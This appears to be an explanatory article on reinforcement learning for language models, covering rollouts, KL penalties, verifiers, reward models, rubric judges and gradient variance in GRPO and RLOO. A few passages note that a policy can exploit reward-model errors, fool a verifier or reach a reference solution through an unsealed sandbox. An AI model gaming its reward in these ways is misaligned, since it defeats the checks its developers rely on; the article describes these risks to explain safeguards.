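# Reward sources, gradient noise and rollout cost in reinforcement learning for language models

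## What happens in one step of reinforcement learning on a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It produces an answer by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers first train the network to predict very large amounts of existing text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they train it to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Reinforcement learning is one post-training method. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

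The reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how much people would like the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier, which may, for example, compare the answer with the known solution of a maths problem or run a program against a set of tests.

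RLHF became the standard recipe with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and rank outputs, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then optimised the language model against it using the PPO algorithm. Human raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Two years later, in *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and called the method RLVR. The gains were modest. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school maths, and its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. OpenAI's o1 had already shown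 that much larger runs bring larger gains, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) spread the method, with open weights and a published recipe. Its R1-Zero model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. In December 2026, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) described a recent model, Beam, whose reinforcement learning took more GPU time than its pretraining.

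### The step, with numbers

The sections that follow all use the same example. A model with 32 billion parameters trains on 64 prompts per step. For each prompt, it generates a group of G = 16 answers, each 8,000 tokens long. A single update of the weights therefore uses 64 × 16 = 1,024 answers, or about 8.2 million generated tokens.

The sizes in the running example are realistic. DeepSeek-R1 used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per step. The Hugging Face model card for *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* gives that family's default as 64 prompts with 8 answers each, which is also 512. The running example's batch is twice as large. Its answers are a little shorter than those of the Allen Institute for AI's open 32-billion-parameter model, documented in *Olmo 3* (2025), which averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

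The step begins when the software draws 64 prompts from a training set, say competition problems with known solutions. It sends them to machines that each hold a copy of the current model and use it to generate outputs. The model is called the policy in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. A complete output sampled from the policy is a rollout. If the model can search the web or run code, the rollout also includes the tool calls and their results. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the time spent waiting for the tools then adds to the rollout's cost. The sampling is deliberately random so that repeated attempts at a problem, say sixteen of them, differ and can be compared.

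In the running example, a verifier then scores each rollout by checking its final answer, returning 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This score is an outcome reward, a single number for all 8,000 tokens.

The software then turns scores into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout did than a baseline. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, uses the average score of the prompt's group of rollouts as the baseline. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts for a prompt are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. On an easier prompt with 12 correct rollouts, the advantages are 0.25 and −0.75. Successes therefore count for more when they are rare, as do failures. DeepSeek-R1 also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which in the first example turns 0.75 and −0.25 into about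 1.73 and −0.58. *Olmo 3* leaves that division out because dividing inflates the weight of prompts that are almost always or almost never solved.

The training software then updates the weights. For every token of every rollout, it computes the small change to the weights that would make that token more probable, multiplies that change by the rollout's advantage, and averages over the batch. This makes tokens in correct rollouts more likely and tokens in wrong ones less likely. Because one score covers the whole rollout, a false start in the middle of a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The difference between them shows up only over many rollouts, because false starts occur more often in failed ones. PPO and GRPO also include a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio.

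Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the generating machines, and the next step starts from a slightly different policy. Training is on-policy when the update changes the same weights that produced the rollouts. Many runs relax this. DeepSeek-R1's training run generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, so the model had already changed fifteen times before it was trained on the last batch. Olmo's developers went further and replaced the weights while rollouts were still being generated, so one long rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the model. The number of updates between generating a rollout and training on it is called the policy lag.

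### How this differs from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to adapt a pretrained model, needs no rollouts. It uses prompts and good answers collected in advance, and training makes every token of those answers more likely. The data stay the same as the model changes, so most of the computation goes into learning from them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on rollouts it generates itself. Each update makes the model slightly different from the one that produced the old rollouts, so it has to generate new ones.

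Each time reinforcement learning returns to a prompt, the model produces new attempts, including new mistakes to move away from. A second pass over demonstrations only shows it the same text again, and Ouyang and colleagues saw their supervised models start to overfit, by the usual held-out measure, after a single pass. Lambert puts ordinary instruction tuning at one or two passes and says that RLVR can involve hundreds or thousands over a small set of problems, but R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times in 10,400 steps.

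Imitation also depends on the quality of the examples. Olmo's developers took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned and fine-tuned it further on answers from the larger Qwen3 32B. Its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and they suspect that the new answers were weaker than the data it had already seen. Reinforcement learning from a similar starting point did not require better answers to imitate, and it raised the average from 70.1 to 71.9, though this gain is small and comes from one run.

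### The objective and the KL penalty

What the loop tries to maximise is the expected reward, meaning the average score over prompts from the training set and rollouts from the policy. Many runs subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)\right]$$

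Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a rollout, *r* the reward, π<sub>θ</sub> the policy and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual calculation. For a rollout that the policy has just written, the software adds up the log-probabilities that the policy gave to its tokens and subtracts the same sum computed with the reference model. The penalty is zero when both models give the text the same probability, and large when the policy has come to favour text that the reference would hardly ever write.

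The effect of β depends on the length of the rollouts and the scale of the reward. Suppose that in the running example the policy makes each token of its own rollouts about 1% more likely than the reference does. The log-probabilities then differ by 0.01 per token, or 80 over 8,000 tokens. With DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, the penalty is 0.08, which is minor next to a reward of 1. With the β of 0.05 that Tülu 3 used for its 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty would be 4, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. Tülu 3 could use that value because it gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and capped responses at 2,048 tokens.

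RLHF adopted the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score may find and exploit the model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was trained.

The penalty also preserves variety. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each rollout by exp(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). A prompt that the reference model solves 25% of the time would reach about 48% at β = 1 and 99.99% at β = 0.1. Correct rollouts keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so the optimal policy still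 produces all the correct solutions that the reference model could. As β shrinks, this policy approaches what *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. Without any penalty, a policy that always produces the same correct solution scores as well as one that produces fifty different ones. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this kind of collapse as the main reason to have the penalty.

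The penalty cannot distinguish a good change from a bad one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows formally that it limits how much the policy changes, regardless of direction. A better method of proof and a trick that fools the verifier receive the same penalty if they are equally far from the reference.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR still needs the penalty. Lambert and colleagues found that weaker penalties let the model drift further and that more drift typically went with lower average scores, although in one set of runs the model that drifted most had the highest average. *Olmo 3* drops the penalty, calls this common practice, and reports neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it to maintain stability and varied outputs, and suggests that the argument for removing it applies mostly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. That can't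 be the whole explanation, since Olmo's model had been through both supervised and preference tuning before reinforcement learning. However, the Hugging Face model card reports that open-ended chat scores dropped by 10.5 points after 1,850 further steps on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, again without a penalty. Nobody ran the same steps with a penalty, so the drop may have other causes. A reasonable reading is that a sound verifier removes the original reason for the penalty, but that abilities no reward covers can still decline. DeepSeek-R1 kept a penalty with a very small β and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which slows the drift without limiting how far it can go.

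### Noise, cost and the kind of reward

The 1,024 rollouts in a step are a sample. Another draw of prompts and rollouts would contain different lucky guesses and slips, and would push the weights in a somewhat different direction. This noise falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data, which means 256 prompts instead of 64, with 4,096 rollouts and about 33 million tokens per step. Generating those tokens is the main expense. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that generating rollouts accounted for 87% of the energy used in preference tuning and reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model.

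How much the model can learn from a rollout depends on the reward. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, so the running example generates 8.2 million tokens to obtain at most 1,024 bits, and fewer if the model nearly always succeeds or fails. When all 16 rollouts for a prompt get the same score, every advantage in the group is zero, and the group's 128,000 tokens provide no information about how to solve the problem. A reward model gives a graded score and can distinguish between two rollouts that a verifier would score the same. But its errors, unlike sampling noise, don't average out over more rollouts. If it scores long answers too highly, using four times as many rollouts only gives a more precise estimate of a gradient that still pushes the model towards long answers.

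## How do verifiers and learned reward models produce a score?

An answer checker compares the rollout with a stored solution, a reward model scores it using what it has learned from human preferences, and a judge scores it using written instructions. This section applies them to two prompts adapted from Lambert. The first asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, which is 77. The second asks for a short essay on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by making a choice.

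### Comparing an answer with a reference

To score the maths rollout, a verifier first extracts the final answer with a simple text search. By convention, the model puts this answer in a box command from LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. The verifier then normalises the answer, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs, and compares it with the reference. Here both are 77, so the reward is 1, regardless of the model's reasoning.

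Comparison is harder when the same value can take several forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a typical sequence of checks. The program looks for an exact text match, then for two numbers that differ by no more than 0.01%, and finally uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to test whether the two expressions are equal. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weights coding model, describes a checker that rewrites and simplifies both answers in many ways and accepts the rollout if the two sets of expressions overlap. It also accepts the rollout if Math-Verify, a separate library, classifies the answers as equivalent. Accepting a match from either checker recovers correct answers that one of them misses, but it also lets through every wrong answer that either one accepts.

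Small choices in these programs have large effects. When Xin reworded reference answers without changing their meaning, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the new versions. Many of the rejections were due to spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. The 0.01% tolerance also made one checker accept 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. Models don't produce each kind of rewording equally often, so these figures are not the error rates of a training run.

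The essay has no final answer to extract, but a program can still check anything it can count. *Olmo 3* uses such checks for instruction following. A set of functions tests each constraint in the prompt, and the reward is 1 only if the response meets them all. These functions could confirm that the essay has fewer than 300 words and uses the word "alternative", but they would give the same reward to an essay that meets both constraints and explains the concept wrongly.

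### Running code and checking proofs

For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a minimal version, which writes the code and a set of unit tests to a temporary directory, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the tests might require fib(0) = 0, fib(1) = 1 and fib(10) = 55. Any program that passes the tests earns the reward, even if it looks nothing like the reference solution. That is why the inventors of RLVR chose the word "verifiable". According to Lambert, they had first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards.

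A real run needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can't do damage or access the answer. *CodeLift* (2026), which trains models on tasks from software repositories, turns off network access and replaces the repository's history with a single commit, since either could expose the reference solution. Olmo's developers run the tests on a cloud service so that slow programs don't delay training. They tried both an all-or-nothing reward, which gives 0 to a program that passes nine tests out of ten, and the share of tests passed, which gives the same program 0.9.

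The tests need checking too, especially when a model writes them. *Code-A1* (2026) runs each new test against a known correct solution and discards any that the solution fails. When a model wrote both the solution and the tests, Olmo's pipeline kept only problems whose solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then deleted the failed tests. The solution and the remaining tests therefore agree, but both could rest on the same misreading of the problem.

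Proof checkers apply the strictest rule. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, both the theorem and its proof are code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and definitions. For the maths prompt, the theorem would be that the primes below 20 add up to 77, and the model would have to supply a proof as well as the number. Lean can also score tasks with no final answer to check, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes. It can't score the essay, because "this is a good explanation" is not a formal statement.

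### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model can learn to score the essay from human comparisons, without anyone writing down what makes an essay good. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, notes that InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Developers can also infer preferences from existing data. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and treated the story with more votes in each pair as the preferred one.

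The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number, *r*, instead of probabilities for the next token. A small added layer computes *r* from the network's internal state at the last token. This number depends on the prompt and the entire rollout, because the state at the last token draws on all the text before it.

Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e<sup>*r*</sup> gives the probability that a person prefers answer *y*<sup>+</sup> to answer *y*<sup>−</sup>:

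$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives two essays on opportunity cost scores of 1.8 and 0.6. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose the first essay 77% of the time. The loss is 0.26 if the labeller chooses the first essay and 1.46 if they choose the second. In the second case, the training step pushes the scores towards the opposite order. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model gave to the essay the labeller didn't choose, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in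 the second, so surprising choices change the model more.

Scores of 101.8 and 100.6 would produce the same prediction as 1.8 and 0.6, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so it never fixes where zero lies, and the zero point can differ between prompts. A score of 1.8 therefore doesn't show that an essay is good, or that it is better than a maths answer that scored 0.6. This does little harm in GRPO, because the group baseline removes any offset that the rollouts share.

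The size of the gap between two scores reflects only how likely a labeller is to prefer one essay to the other. A gap of 1.2 corresponds to odds of about 3.3 to 1 that a labeller prefers the first essay. If nearly all labellers agree on an improvement, the gap should be large even if the improvement is trivial. Llama 2's developers tried to correct for this by adding a margin to the loss when labellers reported a strong preference, but Lambert reports that Llama 3's developers dropped it because the benefit had shrunk.

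On the maths prompt, the same reward model would give the answers 77 and 78 a score each. Neither score is the probability that the answer is correct, and if labellers tended to favour clear presentation, a well-presented 78 could score higher than 77. An outcome reward model suits this task better. It uses much the same network but is trained on single solutions labelled correct or incorrect, rather than on pairs, so it learns to predict correctness.

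### Grading with a language model

A judge writes its verdict as text. A judge trained for this purpose is also called a generative reward model. The prompt contains instructions, the question, one or two answers, and a required format for the verdict. A program then reads the verdict.

The simplest method is to have a language model grade the response. For general chat, *Olmo 3* uses the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as a judge, prompting it for a score between 0 and 1 and including a reference answer where one exists. On the maths prompt, a judge with the reference only has to recognise that "seventy-seven" means 77, whereas a judge without it has to solve the problem. On the essay, the judge can check facts against the reference, but a good essay may differ from it in almost every sentence.

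In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to show the judge a reference answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the judge had graded its training responses from 1 to 10 without a reference answer, and 31.7% when the judge could see one.

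Judges can also compare two answers, and they tend to do this better than they grade a single answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar reward model and a generative one on the same preferences. The generative model was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of that advantage disappeared when its verdicts were used as rewards. The usual conversion compares each rollout with a reference response and uses the probability of the token for "the rollout is better" as the reward. If the judge reasons first, the reasoning has often settled the verdict before that token, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and no longer gives a useful grade.

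Wang and colleagues instead set a rollout's reward to the number of other rollouts in its group that it beats. Their method raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 would take 120 judge calls, so they also propose comparing each rollout with a few fixed responses. With two fixed responses, this takes 32 calls. Unlike scalar scores, comparisons can form cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method breaks these cycles by giving priority to the verdicts that the judge repeats most consistently. The order of presentation can also affect the verdict, so Raychev and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and discard the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.

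### Turning a rubric into one number

A rubric replaces one broad question about quality with several narrow ones. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each prompt and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One version of their method has the judge mark every item as met (*c* = 1) or not met (*c* = 0) and combines the marks with weights *w*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

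The table applies their weights to two invented essays on opportunity cost.

| Rubric item | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative given up | 1.0 (essential) | met | not met |
| Works through one example correctly | 1.0 (essential) | met | met |
| Includes costs other than money, such as time | 0.7 (important) | not met | met |
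| Distinguishes opportunity cost from money already spent | 0.3 (optional) | not met | met |
| Avoids adding up all the alternatives | 0.9 (pitfall) | met | met |

Both essays earn 2.9 of 3.9 points and receive a reward of 0.74, although B never defines opportunity cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a gate. The judge can score an item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the whole reward becomes 0 if the rollout fails any essential item or only partly meets two of them. Essay A would keep its reward of 0.74, and B would receive 0.

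Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the full rubric and having it return one overall grade, instead of computing a weighted sum. This did best overall in their experiments, though the weighted sum makes it easier to see why a rollout got its score. A model trained with the overall grade scored 35.9% on HealthBench, about four points more than one trained with a judge given only a reference answer. Rubrics written without the reference led to 32.0%, so nearly all of that gain depended on the rubric's writer having seen it. Rubrics by human experts led to 34.8%, too close to 35.9% to say which kind is better.

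Rubrics word pitfalls in different ways, and a developer who mixed up the conventions would reward mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in the last row of the table, so meeting the item adds points. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the judge sees one criterion at a time and answers PRESENT if the response contains the mistake, which the software then records as 0. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the judge sees all the criteria together and answers yes or no to each, with evidence. "Met" on an item with negative points again means that the mistake is present.

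For the maths prompt, a rubric could have one item, "the final answer is 77". Gunjal and colleagues point out that a rubric like this is equivalent to RLVR. Further items could cover the working. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning which a right-or-wrong reward would miss.

### How the sources compare

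| Source | Tasks | Output | Human data | Work per rollout | As the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Problems with a known answer | 0 or 1 | A reference answer per problem | A short program | The rule holds, but new answer formats can defeat it |
| Unit tests | Programs | 0 or 1, or share passed | Tests, which models can draft | Running the code in a sandbox | The rule holds for the behaviour tested |
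| Lean | Formal theorems | 0 or 1 | A formal statement per problem | Checking the proof | The rule holds for the statement given |
| Reward model | Any text | Graded | Many comparisons | One pass through a network | Less reliable on unfamiliar rollouts |
| Judge or rubric | Any text | A grade, a choice or a weighted sum | None required; references help | Reading the rollout and writing one or more verdicts | Can become less reliable |

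Some scorers take more resources to run than others because they have to write more text. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a reward model processes a complete rollout in a single pass, which is much more efficient than generating it token by token. The running example needs 1,024 such passes per step. A judge also has to generate its verdict, for which *Olmo 3* allows up to 2,048 tokens. If the judge graded 7 to 20 rubric items separately, one step would take 7,168 to 20,480 calls.

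*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to reduce this work on a task close to the essay, writing eight-sentence biographies. Before training, 65.3% of the claims were correct. Training against a reward model raised this to 72.3% with no fact checks. Checking every claim against Wikipedia raised it to 86.7% but took about 439,000 checks. In the paper's own method, a second model learns to pick out claims that are likely to be false, and the software checks only those. This took about 77,000 checks and reached 88.9%. Verifying a few well-chosen claims therefore worked better in this experiment than predicting the quality of the whole text, but it requires a trustworthy way to check a claim, and none exists for claims about style or clarity.

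A scorer's reliability during training is harder to measure, because most tests use a fixed set of answers. Reward models become less reliable as the policy moves away from their training data, which is why RLHF uses a KL penalty. Judges have a similar weakness. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before choosing a story with judges that answer at once. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the judges that answered at once produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

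In one pair of runs, Raychev and colleagues rated the policies with Elo, the chess rating system, using comparisons by a separate 32-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the other peaked at 961. This is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to decide which scorer to train with. It doesn't prove that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two kinds of judge also had different training, and the model that rated the policies agreed with Reddit's voters only 79% of the time.

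A stronger policy can also be harder to check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a model that judged solutions without a reference. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. The review treats a similar decline in verifiers with a reference as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Why the boundary is blurred

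Many current systems use both programs and models to check responses, so the division between verifiers and judges is not strict. *Olmo 3* lists its language-model judges among its verifiers. Yu and colleagues, who work on questions about images, choose the method for each item. Items that need interpretation go to a judge. If an item has a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model never sees the target, because it might copy the right value even if the response contains a wrong one. The comparison is exact, but the score can still be wrong if the model misreads the response.

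A model can also write the verifier. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a policy to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each statement. These programs are ordinary code, and they produce the reward during training. Trust in that reward rests on a manual review, in which one author checked 177 of the programs' decisions and traced no error to a faulty program.

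*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that Lean's kernel certifies a proof of the formal statement it receives, which may not be the problem someone meant to pose. People still have to check that the two match. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation of a problem that involves subtraction can become a different theorem. In one benchmark problem, the translated assumptions contradicted each other, and because anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof passed without solving the original problem. The paper's automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants produced 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be harmless, and the variants overlap, but 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong.

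## Why is a gradient computed from sampled rollouts noisy?

The gradient is noisy even when the scorer makes no mistakes, because each training step uses only a small sample of the answers the model could write. The amount of noise depends on rollout length, batch size, and the baseline subtracted from each reward.

### From expected reward to a single rollout

For one prompt *x*, the expected reward is the sum, over all possible rollouts *y*, of each rollout's probability times its reward. The gradient of this sum is the direction in which a small change to the weights θ raises it fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

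$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

No computer can go through every possible 8,000-token answer. However, the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, which means that ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over rollouts from the policy, and sampling can estimate an average:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

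A rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. One rollout of *T* tokens therefore gives the estimate

$$\hat g = r(x,y)\, S(y), \qquad S(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the score-function estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 as part of the REINFORCE algorithm. Each token gradient *s<sub>t</sub>* is a vector with one entry per weight (32 billion in the running example), and a small step along it makes that token more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert writes all the policy-gradient methods in this form. They differ mainly in how they compute the number that multiplies each token gradient.

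The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible rollouts is the true gradient. This holds whether the reward comes from a unit test, Lean or a judge, because the derivation never differentiates the reward. But a single estimate can be far from the true gradient. For example, suppose a toy model with one weight θ answers correctly with probability *p* = σ(θ) = 0.25, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The true gradient of the expected reward is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.1875. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − *p* = 0.75 for the correct answer and −*p* = −0.25 for the wrong one. REINFORCE multiplies this gradient by the reward, so its estimate is 0.75 after a correct answer and 0 after a wrong one. These estimates average to 0.1875 because the model is correct a quarter of the time, but neither is close to that value.

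### One number for thousands of tokens

Longer rollouts make this worse. At any point in a rollout, the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, and a change in the weights can't alter that total. The average token gradient at that point is therefore zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_t \mid x, y_{<t}] = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v|x,y_{<t})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v|x,y_{<t}) = \nabla \sum_v \pi_\theta(v|x,y_{<t}) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

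A token contributes to the true gradient only if choosing it changes the expected reward. Suppose one token out of 8,000 decides whether the answer is right. The other 7,999 contribute nothing on average, but the estimate still includes their gradients, each multiplied by the reward. The gradients add up like the steps of a random walk, so the length of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If all the token gradients are equally long, the sum is about √8,000 ≈ 89 times as long as the deciding token's gradient.

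Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, state this as a bound. Let the reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the average squared length of a token gradient be at most *C* at every position. Squaring the length of *S* gives *T* squared lengths plus a cross term for every pair of different tokens. The cross terms average zero, because the later token's gradient averages zero whatever came before it. The variance *V* of a single-rollout estimate, meaning its average squared distance from its own mean, therefore satisfies

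$$V \le \mathbb{E}\left[r^2\,\|S\|^2\right] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2 \le C\,T$$

The bound grows linearly with rollout length because the total reward stays between 0 and 1 at any length. If each token received its own reward and these were summed, the bound would grow with the cube of the length.

This is an upper bound, and actual rollouts can stay well below it. A token that the model was almost certain to write has a gradient close to zero, so a long rollout full of routine algebra can be less noisy than a short one full of guesses. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated the total squared gradient of rollouts to the same prompt and found that some longer ones had lower totals than shorter ones.

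### Why subtracting a baseline is free

If the model solves a prompt every time, the true gradient is zero, but REINFORCE still pushes up the probability of every rollout it happens to sample. The pushes cancel only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline *b* from the reward removes most of this noise, and it doesn't change the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right] = b\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y|x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

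The proof takes the baseline *b* outside the sum, which is valid only if *b* doesn't depend on the sampled rollout *y*. The baseline can depend on the prompt and on other rollouts. If each token has a separate baseline, that baseline can also depend on the text before the token.

In the toy model, subtracting a baseline equal to the success rate of 0.25 from the reward changes the two possible estimates from 0.75 and 0 to 0.5625 and 0.0625. Their expected value is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047. In a real run the success rate is unknown, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, while the group methods use the average of the rewards they have just sampled.

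### RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the *other* rollouts in its group. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares it with the average of the whole group, *r̄*, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, σ. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, omits this division and GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each rollout.

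$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

The RLOO baseline leaves out the rollout's own reward, so the proof above applies and the estimate is unbiased. The full group mean includes that reward, which breaks the condition, but the damage is only a change of scale. Write *m* for the mean of the other rewards. Then *r̄* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* + (*G* − 1)*m*)/*G*, and

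$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - m)$$

Every Dr. GRPO advantage is thus (*G* − 1)/*G* times the RLOO advantage. With *G* = 16 rollouts, the average gradient has the right direction and 15/16 (94%) of the right length. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. Wei and colleagues add that updates from common optimisers such as AdamW depend little on the gradient's overall length.

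The table works through the group from the running example, with 4 correct rollouts and 12 wrong ones.

| Method | Baseline for a correct rollout | Baseline for a wrong rollout | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 3/15 = 0.200 | 4/15 = 0.267 | 0.800 | −0.267 |
| Dr. GRPO | 4/16 = 0.250 | 4/16 = 0.250 | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| GRPO | 0.250, then divide by 0.433 | 0.250, then divide by 0.433 | 1.732 | −0.577 |

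In all three rows, a correct rollout's advantage is three times as large in magnitude as a wrong one's, and the 16 advantages add up to zero. The rollouts are all equally long, so for this prompt alone the three methods push the weights in the same direction. If the lengths differed, GRPO's averaging over tokens would give each token of a short rollout more weight than each token of a long one, and its direction would differ from the other two.

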